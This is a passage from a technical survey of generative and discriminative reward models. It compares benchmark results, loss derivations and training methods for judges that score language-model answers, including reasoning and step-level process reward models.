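The first stage needs no labels. In the second, the model learns to predict the label of the preferred answer. Both stages used the same 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with the preferences hidden in the first stage, so the model saw no additional text. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model ranked correctly, for versions built on Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. HHH-Alignment tests whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

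| Model (8B / 3B) | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3 / 68.3 | 74.1 / 72.8 | 76.0 / 76.1 |
| Discriminative, with an added answer-writing loss | 72.7 / 65.6 | 77.4 / 71.2 | 79.7 / 72.4 |
| Direct GenRM | 66.8 / 65.3 | 80.0 / 78.8 | 80.3 / 77.2 |
| Direct GenRM with label smoothing | 67.9 / 66.2 | 80.7 / 79.0 | 79.5 / 78.1 |
| GRAM (label smoothing and the first stage) | 70.4 / 70.6 | 85.1 / 83.6 | 85.4 / 81.9 |

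The last two rows differ only in the first stage, which added 4.4 points on RewardBench for the larger model and 4.6 for the smaller. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 5,000 comparisons of summaries. A reward model without the first stage reached 56.5% accuracy. A first stage on general text that contained no summaries raised this to 67.4%, and one on summaries alone raised it to 74.7%. Much of the benefit evidently comes from learning what answers in a given field look like, even when nobody has marked which ones are good.

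Discriminative models can also be trained jointly. The one in the second row of the table keeps an output matrix during training, uses it to learn to write answers, and discards it afterwards. This helped the 8B model on all three tests but hurt the 3B model on all three. Joint training is simpler with a GenRM, because the verdict is one more token to predict and the model needs no second output layer.

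Most of the lead that Zhang and colleagues report over discriminative models comes from written reasoning, which a standard scoring layer can't produce. But the score that follows the reasoning need not come from a token. They also describe a concurrent design by Ankner and colleagues in which a language model writes a critique and a scoring layer then computes the score from it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

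Zhang and colleagues found a small piece of evidence that generative judges generalise better than discriminative ones. They trained judges on GSM8K and tested them on much harder competition problems. The generative judges chose better answers at all three model sizes, and the reasoning GenRM had the largest lead.

The table above shows a clearer pattern. The discriminative model beat the plain direct GenRM by 2.5 points at 8B and 3.0 at 3B on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, but the GenRM led by 5.9 and 6.0 points on RewardBench, which neither had trained on. The Unified-Feedback test set has only 1,000 comparisons, so a 2.5-point gap could be partly luck, though the discriminative model led at both sizes. The GenRM's lead on RewardBench is harder to dismiss because it rests on about 3,000 comparisons.

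Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Best-of-N. They scored the chosen answers with two other reward models, one trained on Unified-Feedback and one on preference data closer to the test questions. The discriminative model's choices scored well with the first and less well with the second, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to its training data. When the baseline models chose from more than about 54 answers, their scores from the second model began to fall, while GRAM had less of this problem.

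One might suspect the loss function, since the discriminative model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss and the GenRM on next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues show that the two are closely related. Let d be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one. If the model chooses only between two labels, the ordinary token loss is −log σ(d). Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong label:

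$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

The first term has the Bradley-Terry form, and the second penalises large gaps. Wang and colleagues present label smoothing as the link between generative and discriminative training. Their algebra is correct, but the link does not depend on smoothing, because with ε = 0 the token loss already has the Bradley-Terry form.

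Smoothing limits the model's confidence. The loss is lowest where σ(−d) = ε, or d = log((1 − ε)/ε). Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, where the correct label has a probability of 0.9. Widening the gap to 4 would raise that probability to 0.98 but also raise the loss from 0.33 to 0.42. They call smoothing critical for GRAM, but adding it to the plain GenRM raised RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points at 8B and 0.2 at 3B.

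If the losses have the same shape, the difference in generalisation probably has another cause. The discriminative model scores each answer separately, while the GenRM reads both together and, in this test, in both orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading two answers and a prompt makes the training task harder and so discourages overfitting. Their experiment therefore compares pairwise with pointwise judging as much as it compares token probabilities with a scoring layer.

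### Judging one answer at a time

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though it mainly studies implicit reward models, which score an answer by the probability of the answer's own text. In its appendices, it also tests direct GenRMs that see one answer at a time and give the probability of "Yes", trained without any solution-writing loss.

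They started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each kind of reward model on the same comparisons. One training set had 2,000 comparisons of chat answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the other had 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring layer | Direct GenRM | Implicit |
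|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths problems from RewardBench | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The results don't show a consistent advantage from pretraining for the GenRM, though one should be easy to see with so little training data. After training on chat, the scoring layer was 3.8 points ahead on familiar data, and the two were level on everything else. After training on maths, the GenRM was 5.8 points ahead on chat and code, but neither did much better than guessing. The scoring layer led by 7 points on unfamiliar maths problems.

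The two still had different losses. The scoring layer learned from the Bradley-Terry loss which answer in each pair was better, while the GenRM had to learn "Yes" for every chosen answer and "No" for every rejected one. Those labels suit maths, where the rejected solution is wrong. In chat, a rejected answer may be good and a chosen one may be poor, because the choice only shows which answer in the pair was better. The labels then conflict with the answers' actual quality, which probably accounts for some of the GenRM's deficit on familiar chat data.

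Wang and colleagues found a lead on unfamiliar data, but it did not appear reliably in judges that see one answer at a time. This makes it more likely that reading both answers caused the lead, though it doesn't prove it, because the studies also differ in dataset and amount of training data.

### Why implicit reward models fail on new wording

Implicit reward models are easy to confuse with GenRMs because both take a score from a language model's token probabilities. But an implicit reward model scores an answer without giving a verdict, using the log-ratio from DPO, β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). If training has raised the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.03 and β is 0.1, the score is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11. Any language model trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, without further training. Such models usually rank answers less accurately than models with a scoring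 layer, and Razin and colleagues investigated why.

One explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words of an answer. In the simplest case, answers are one token long and training changes only the last layer. If the chosen answer is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", both follow the same prompt, with hidden state h, so the softmax denominators cancel. The difference between the two scores then depends only on (w_Yes − w_No) · h, where w_Yes and w_No are rows of the output matrix, and training changes only those two rows. For a new pair such as "Certainly" and "Nope", the rows don't change, the shared denominator shifts both scores by the same amount, and the model can do no better than guess.

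A scoring layer has one row of weights for all answers. With learning rate η, a training step on one comparison changes the score of any new answer by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where g is a positive number that is larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. If "Certainly" and "Yes" have similar hidden states, training on "Yes" also raises the score of "Certainly". The hidden state of an answer reflects its meaning, so the lesson can carry over to different words.

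With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one word tends to lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including its synonyms. Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement in four fixed phrasings, and the rejected answers expressed disagreement in four others. All the models learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a scoring layer still got 100% right, while the implicit reward models got about 2%.

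Direct GenRMs also ranked the paraphrases perfectly. They are trained to predict only "Yes" or "No", whatever words the answer contains, so the answer affects training mainly through the hidden state, as it does with a scoring layer. The weakness of implicit reward models is therefore not a reason to distrust scores from verdict tokens.

The larger experiment partly supports this finding. Implicit models trailed models with a scoring layer by 10.6 points on familiar chat data and by 6.3 points on paraphrased and translated answers. But when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, the implicit ones did best, by about 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

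They also reject the common alternative explanation that an implicit reward model must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. The score measures only the change in an answer's probability, so a small change can be enough. To separate correct answers from incorrect ones by 0.5 with β = 0.1, the probability of writing a correct answer needs to rise by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. If that probability starts at one in a billion, the model can judge well while still writing a correct answer only once in about 7 million attempts.

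A model can learn to judge solutions without learning to produce them, as a test with Hamiltonian cycles shows. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network of points that visits each point once, and it is easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scoring layer, but they wrote no correct routes themselves. Joint training may still make solving and judging help each other.

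### When the right answer depends on the request

If instruction-following helps a judge, the benefit should appear when the best answer depends on what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four answers to the same task, each in a different style. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that the answer fits best and two paraphrases of that request. In one set, about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse definition suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a workshop for teenagers.

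A reward model that ignored the request would rank the four answers the same way every time. Each answer is the right one equally often, so this model would get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four in 25% of cases. It would also score 100% on ranking consistency, the share of cases in which all three wordings of a request lead to the same ranking, so consistency means little without accuracy. The table gives results, in percent, for four of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested.

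| Model | Source of the score | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained scoring layer | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | Written ranking of all four answers | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "YES" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | Written rating from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |

The best generative judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the best discriminative model but only matched its accuracy, and its rankings were far less stable. This is evidence against using a large prompted model as a drop-in reward model. It is weaker evidence against GenRMs, because all the generative judges in the benchmark were general language models with no training as judges. Part of the instability may also come from the procedure, because Zhou and Li shuffled the four answers before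 showing them to the ranking model. A bias toward certain positions could therefore change the ranking even if the wording of the request made no difference.

Qwen2.5-7B, with its probability of "YES" used as the score, is the closest thing to a direct GenRM. It came within about 3 points of the trained discriminative model in pairwise accuracy, even though it was prompted to judge relevance and factual accuracy instead of style. When the same model wrote a rating from 1 to 10, it got 43.77%, which is below chance because the benchmark counts ties as errors. The token probabilities of a language model not trained as a reward model evidently contain a good deal of usable information about quality, much of which is lost when the model writes a whole number.

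The gap also depended on the kind of task. The probability of "YES" was almost as accurate as the trained scoring layer on maths and code (65.69% against 65.85%), but less accurate on creative and other writing (62.40% against 67.69%). Zhou and Li suggest that the length of the writing answers, which average 1,454 tokens, may make it harder for generative judges to identify the style the user wanted.

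## Writing out the reasoning before the verdict

A reasoning GenRM writes a rationale first and gives its verdict afterwards. Zhang and colleagues show the model a question x and an answer y, followed by the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The model samples a rationale v. Then comes the same yes/no question that a direct GenRM gets, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

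Here I_CoT is the instruction to verify and I is the yes/no question. The formula differs from the direct one only in the text that precedes the verdict. Because v is sampled randomly, the same answer can get different scores on different runs. Zhang and colleagues usually report the mean score over 32 rationales.

In training, the model imitates the rationale as well as the verdict, so someone has to supply a rationale for every judged answer.

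### Why the intermediate text helps

A direct GenRM passes the answer through the same number of layers whether it is judging a one-line sum or a page of algebra, then computes the verdict from the last hidden state. A model that writes out its reasoning first can put intermediate results into the text, where every later token can use them, and each new token brings another pass through all the layers. The verdict still depends on a linear function of a hidden state, but the model computes that state after it has done the checking.

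Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, express the point in terms of information. Let h be the model's representation of the question and answer before it writes anything, c the fact of whether the answer is correct, v the rationale as before, and e the judge's error rate. Their bound is

$$I(v; c \mid h) \;\ge\; H(c \mid h) - H_b(e)$$

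The left side is the information about correctness that the rationale adds to h. On the right, H(c | h) is the uncertainty about correctness that remains given h, and H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Suppose that, given h, the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. H_b(0.1) is 0.47 bits, so the rationale must add at least 0.53 bits of information about whether the answer is correct.

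The bound does not guarantee that a model will write a useful rationale. It is also informative only if h is a lossy summary, such as the last hidden state. If h held everything the model had computed from its input, text sampled from h could add no information about the answer. It matters more in practice that when h already determines the verdict, H(c | h) is close to zero and a rationale can add almost no information.

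### The streaming-services problem

In a problem from the GSM8K test set, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off as a bundle. The question is how much he saves. The proposed solution treats 10 dollars as the normal price of the whole bundle rather than of each service. It therefore prices the bundle at 8 dollars, for a monthly total of 18 dollars and a saving of 42. The bundle actually costs 16 dollars, so the total is 26 and Tim saves 34.

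The discriminative model gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The solution misreads one word, but it is fluent and its arithmetic is right, so little in it looks suspicious. The reasoning GenRM accepted the first two lines. At the third, it wrote that two services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after, and it carried this correction through to 34 before answering "No". The mean probability of "Yes" was 0.0015. If that is the mean over the usual 32 rationales, none can have given "Yes" a probability above 0.048, so every rationale led to a rejection.

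Other cases are less clear-cut. The discriminative model had scored the solution about the songwriter's editing time at 0.84, while the reasoning GenRM gave it a mean score of 0.25. The rationale that Zhang and colleagues print correctly marks the final division as wrong, but it also marks as wrong the line that adds up the hours, which is correct. On a competition problem about the equation of a line, the discriminative model scored the wrong solution at 0.827, while the reasoning GenRM scored it at 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but only slightly.

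In the printed rationales, the judge often labels its own corrected value "Expected Answer", although it was given no expected answer. The phrase comes from how Zhang and colleagues made the training data.

### Rationales written with a solution at hand

A program can write rationales for the word tasks but not for grade-school maths, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the maths rationales. It works poorly to ask a model to verify a solution and keep its rationale whenever its verdict matches the known result, because a yes/no verdict is right half the time by chance.

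Suppose the model properly checks 40% of the solutions and guesses on the rest. Of every 100 rationales, 40 are sound and end in the right verdict, 30 end in the right verdict by luck, and 30 end in the wrong one. The filter removes only the last 30, so in 30 of the 70 rationales left for training (43%), the reasoning had nothing to do with the verdict. Filtering works better for solutions to maths problems, because a model rarely guesses a numerical answer correctly.

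Zhang and colleagues therefore improved the rationales before filtering them. Their prompt asks the model to act as a maths teacher and includes a second solution, labelled "Expected Answer", that reaches the correct result. Comparing two solutions is easier than finding an error unaided. If the reference solution raised the share of proper checks in the example to 90%, only about 5% of the rationales kept by the filter would have reached the right verdict by luck.

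They then discarded rationales with the wrong verdict and removed the reference from the prompt before training. The trained judge sees only the question and the solution, as it will in use, but it learns to imitate rationales written with the correct values available. It apparently learns to work out an expected answer. This fits with the earlier finding that training a judge on correct solutions improves it.

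The same model can write both the reference solution and the solutions under review, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher model, but it does need problems with known answers. The automatic answer checker makes mistakes, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also dropped every solution for which half or more of the rationales contradicted the checker.

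Reference solutions considerably improved the trained judge, and so did training on several rationales for each solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that different rationales contain different errors, which makes it harder for the model to learn any one error.

### Results from 2024

The experiments used Google's open Gemma models as judges, with a 2-billion-parameter (2B) model for the word tasks and 2B, 7B and 9B models for maths. Gemma 2B also wrote the answers to the word tasks, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the maths solutions. On the word tasks, a single attempt succeeded 5% of the time, and choosing answers with the reasoning GenRM raised this to 45.3%, close to what a perfect judge would achieve. On GSM8K, the 9B judge raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4%. Although trained only on grade-school problems, the same judge raised success on the MATH competition problems from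 28% to 44.6% when choosing from 32 solutions.

These starting figures are single-attempt success rates, so the gains include the benefit of having many answers to choose from. The baselines show how much of the gain is due to the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning GenRM with a discriminative model, a model trained with DPO, Gemini 1.0 Pro as a prompted judge, and self-consistency, which uses no judge and takes the most common final answer. The reasoning GenRM beat all of them. On MATH, it needed about 5 solutions to match the discriminative model with 32, though scoring each solution 32 times takes extra compute.

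The margins over the discriminative model are smaller on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The table gives the percentage of questions solved, again with judges trained on grade-school maths.

| MMLU subject | Single attempt | Discriminative model | Reasoning GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
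| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In every subject, the discriminative model gives most of the improvement over a single attempt. The reasoning GenRM adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects. The college and algebra tests have only about 100 questions each, so its lead there is three or four questions. The fact that it leads in every subject is better evidence than the size of its lead in any one.

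Current language models solve nearly all of GSM8K on the first attempt, and these Gemma models are now outdated as judges. The comparison between judges is still informative because they all chose from the same solutions.

### Judging each step

The judges described so far give one verdict on a whole solution, whereas a process reward model judges each step. Its scores show where a solution goes wrong and let a search procedure abandon a bad partial solution early. In the usual benchmark, ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or say that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

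Step labels are expensive, and PRM800K, the best-known set, contains hundreds of thousands of human judgements. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge that reasons can be trained with far fewer. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept 1,000 rationales, covering about 8,000 labels, in which every step verdict matched the human label. Fine-tuning models on these rationales produced ThinkPRM, in sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

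Requiring a match on every step makes the filter much stricter. A judge that guessed eight step labels by coin toss would pass once in 256 attempts on average. Real labels are easier to guess because most steps are correct, but guessing all of them is still harder than guessing one. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a filter that checked only the final verdict. It kept 128,000 rationales, compared with 65,000 for the stricter filter, but produced a clearly worse judge.

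The main comparison was with a discriminative model built on the same network and trained on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. When the models were used to choose answers, its gains were largest on hard problems. Without any training outside maths, ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems. The physics test has 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

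The label count makes ThinkPRM look somewhat more data-efficient than it is, because the smaller versions also learned from the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain over prompting also comes from producing usable verdicts more reliably. Before fine-tuning, the models often looped, ran out of tokens or started solving the problem themselves, and many outputs contained no usable verdict. The 1.5B model improved by more than 70 points of F1, most of which must come from learning to finish the task.

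ThinkPRM writes its verdicts in sequence, so once it has marked one step as incorrect, it is more likely to mark later steps as incorrect too. Khalifa and colleagues call this problem step label interference.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, added program code to the reasoning. For each step, their model writes an analysis and a short program that tests the step. A computer runs the program, and the model reads the output before it gives its verdict. The score of step t is

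$$r_t = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t, v_{1:t}, f_{1:t})$$

where s_t is the question with the earlier steps, a_t the step under review, v_{1:t} the rationales so far and f_{1:t} the outputs of the programs.

Zhao and colleagues label each step automatically. After the step, another model completes the solution 32 to 128 times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. A common rule accepts a step if any completion succeeds, but this lets wrong steps through because a model can recover from a mistake. Their rule instead divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.45 has a ratio of 0.75 and is rejected, although nearly half the completions still succeed. Zhao and colleagues then have QwQ-32B write rationales and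 discard every solution in which its verdict on any step disagrees with the label. This removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 examples.

They also trained a direct GenRM on the same data without the rationales. With 7 billion parameters, it reached an average F1 of 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM reached 75.2 with a single rationale. In another test, which averaged over eight rationales, written analysis alone gave 78.8, code alone 69.6, and the two together 80.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the written analysis.

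This is the most direct evidence in the literature on judging steps that writing a rationale improves the verdict, though two things may inflate the gap. The underlying models had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, so they probably do badly in a format that forbids reasoning. The rationales also contain knowledge from QwQ-32B that a bare label does not. Discriminative models can close much of the gap with more data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on about 344,000 examples, reached 73.5.

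### Step verdicts without step labels

TIPS, which Fan and colleagues introduced alongside the bound on information, trains the judge without step labels. The judge writes a rationale, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge only if its final verdict is right. The training data is 3,200 solutions marked correct or incorrect. The table compares average F1 on ProcessBench.

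| Judge | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None for this task | 60.3 |
| The same model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | About 8,000 human step labels | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B, one rationale | Completions checked by a second model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, discriminative | Completions checked by a second model | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | None for this task | 79.3 |
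| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None for this task | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None for this task | 87.9 |

A second bound explains how outcomes can teach a judge about steps. If ℓ stands for the true step labels, then

$$I(v; \ell \mid h) \;\ge\; I(v; c \mid h) - H(c \mid \ell, h)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. In maths it is small, since a solution whose steps are all valid nearly always has the right answer. A rationale that is informative about the outcome must then be informative about the steps too. The bound applies to the rationale, not to the labels printed after it. The ProcessBench score is the evidence that those labels reflect the information in the rationale.

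TIPS works less well when an agent books a flight or searches the web, as expected, since individual steps in these tasks are less predictive of the final result. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a judge finds an agent's first bad step, TIPS improved three Qwen3 models by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, but it made the 8B model 3.2 points worse on one of the four tasks.

The result seems to conflict with ThinkPRM, where selecting rationales by their final verdict did badly. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model to imitate rationales that reached the right verdict by luck as faithfully as sound ones, whereas reinforcement learning compares many attempts, and over enough of them a careful check reaches the right verdict more often than a guess. The starting model also matters, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking already scored slightly higher than ThinkPRM-14B with prompting alone.

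### When a quick verdict is enough

Most of this evidence comes from maths, where a judge has something to calculate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compared quick and reasoned verdicts over a wider range of tasks. They prompted 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters to mark solutions as correct or incorrect, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with 8,192. Reasoning gave better results for 8 of the 13 models on general questions, but the quick verdict was better for 8 on maths. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the models, with the quick verdict first.

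| Judge | GSM-Plus (maths) | MATH | WinoGrande (pronouns) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 → 91.6 | 93.8 → 92.7 | 71.4 → 94.6 | 76.5 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 → 94.5 | 93.1 → 90.9 | 64.4 → 85.4 | 56.4 → 80.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0 → 90.3 | 92.1 → 91.9 | 93.9 → 92.7 | 86.0 → 85.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 → 67.5 | 42.8 → 58.6 | 48.6 → 70.5 | 46.7 → 58.9 |

This looks like the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, but the task was different because each judge saw the reference answer. A maths verdict therefore required little more than comparing two numbers. A single pass is enough for that, and a rationale can only add mistakes. Laddha and colleagues leave judging without a reference, the harder task that a GenRM usually faces, to future work.

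The prompts may also have favoured the quick verdicts. The quick prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which was all the scoring program checked. A judge that reasoned through the whole solution and rejected a correct final answer because of a faulty step would have been marked wrong.

The large gains on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, are harder to explain. Laddha and colleagues attribute them to the commonsense reasoning the questions require. But the judge was given the correct option here too, so some of the gain may come from identifying which option the solution chose.

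For ratings of quality, the results depend on whose ratings the model is compared with. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, agreed much better than Phi-4 with the scores that two very large language models gave to 80 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.21). Phi-4 agreed slightly better with human ratings of 1,600 summaries (0.52 against 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning).

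### Creative writing

The clearest case of reasoning making a trained judge worse comes from a study of fiction. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired short stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They required the winner to be the newer story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This gave 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

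A discriminative model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and a direct GenRM each agreed with the readers in about 78% of the test pairs. A reasoning GenRM agreed in 72%, and the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed in 73%.

Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. This is plausible because a reader may upvote a story for a funny joke, and no sequence of checks can establish whether the joke is funny. Writing a rationale also limits the judge to reasons it can put into words, while a direct verdict can draw on any patterns in 43,827 pairs that predict upvotes, including some that have little to do with good writing.

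But the experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning from the quality of the rationales. GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales, and when prompted to judge the pairs itself, it agreed with the readers only 70.2% of the time. The reasoning GenRM learned to imitate GPT-4.1 and ended up close to its accuracy, while the other models learned from the votes alone. The reasoning GenRM also judged each pair from a single rationale. Its accuracy rose with model size to 74%, while the direct GenRM's hardly changed, so the gap narrowed.

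## Training a judge to reason

A preference dataset records which answer won but usually not why, so a judge that writes rationales has to learn them from another source. The source matters. The reasoning judge in LitBench imitated GPT-4.1's rationales and ended up little more accurate than GPT-4.1. The earliest methods train the judge to imitate selected rationales. Since 2025, many developers have added reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for a correct verdict and lets it find the reasoning to reach one.

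### Learning from its own rationales

Mahan and colleagues adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for training a model on its own successful reasoning. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a question x with two answers, writes a rationale r and gives the label I of the answer it prefers. They keep the judgements whose label matches the annotator's choice and fine-tune the model on them:

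$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STaR-SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log p_\theta(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

The fine-tuned model then writes new rationales, and the cycle repeats.

This version, STaR-SFT, hardly changed the judge. It agreed with 67.4% of held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset it had trained on, while the same model without this training agreed with 67.75% when prompted to reason. The filter is probably too weak, because there are only two possible verdicts and many rationales reach the right one by luck, as with yes/no verdicts on maths solutions. It also removes only a third of the text, leaving text the model already tends to write.

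STaR-DPO also uses the judgements that STaR-SFT throws away. It pairs a rationale and verdict that were right (r_w, I_w) with a rationale and verdict that were wrong (r_l, I_l), and applies the DPO loss to the two texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STaR-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

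Suppose training has multiplied the probability of the right judgement by e² and divided that of the wrong one by e³. With β = 0.1, the difference inside the sigmoid is 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. Training pushes the probability of an argument both up and down if it appears equally often in right and wrong judgements, so it should act mainly on what distinguishes the right judgements from the wrong ones.

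Mahan and colleagues trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, no training | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
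| Direct GenRM | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

Reasoning brought no advantage on test data similar to the training data. A Bradley-Terry model also reached 73–74% on UltraFeedback and about 94% on UltraInteract. Reasoning did help on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where STaR-DPO beat the direct GenRM by 16.4 points after training on UltraInteract. The direct GenRM did worse on these questions than the untrained model, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On the rest of RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, 3 points below the untrained model.

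The 3-point lead after training on UltraFeedback is less secure. It comes mostly from safety questions, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best judge without reasoning scored 81.8%. The reasoning judges' scores also come from voting over 32 rationales, which adds about as many points as the lead.

One test question asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred B because it is more detailed. The judge trained with STaR-DPO also wrote that A lacks detail, but chose A because the user had asked for two species.

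### Rationales written with the answer known

STaR has a second way of producing rationales for comparisons that the model judges incorrectly. The model receives the correct verdict and writes a rationale that leads to it, so every comparison yields a training example.

Judges trained on these hindsight rationales matched STaR-DPO on held-out data from both training sets but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were off-policy, meaning that the judge would rarely have written such text itself. The judge can reproduce what it has learned on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it drifts into its own way of writing and has to reach a verdict from a kind of text it never saw in training.

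Their experiments with rationales written by other models partly support this. A judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained model on both. Another judge started with GPT-4's rationales, and two further rounds of training on its own raised its score from 62.9% to 71.7% on UltraFeedback and from 69.6% to 78.3% on RewardBench. But off-policy text can't be the whole explanation, because when the first rationales came from Llama 3.1 70B, the same procedure lowered the RewardBench score from 77.1% to 63.4%, even though the judge had written the later rationales itself.

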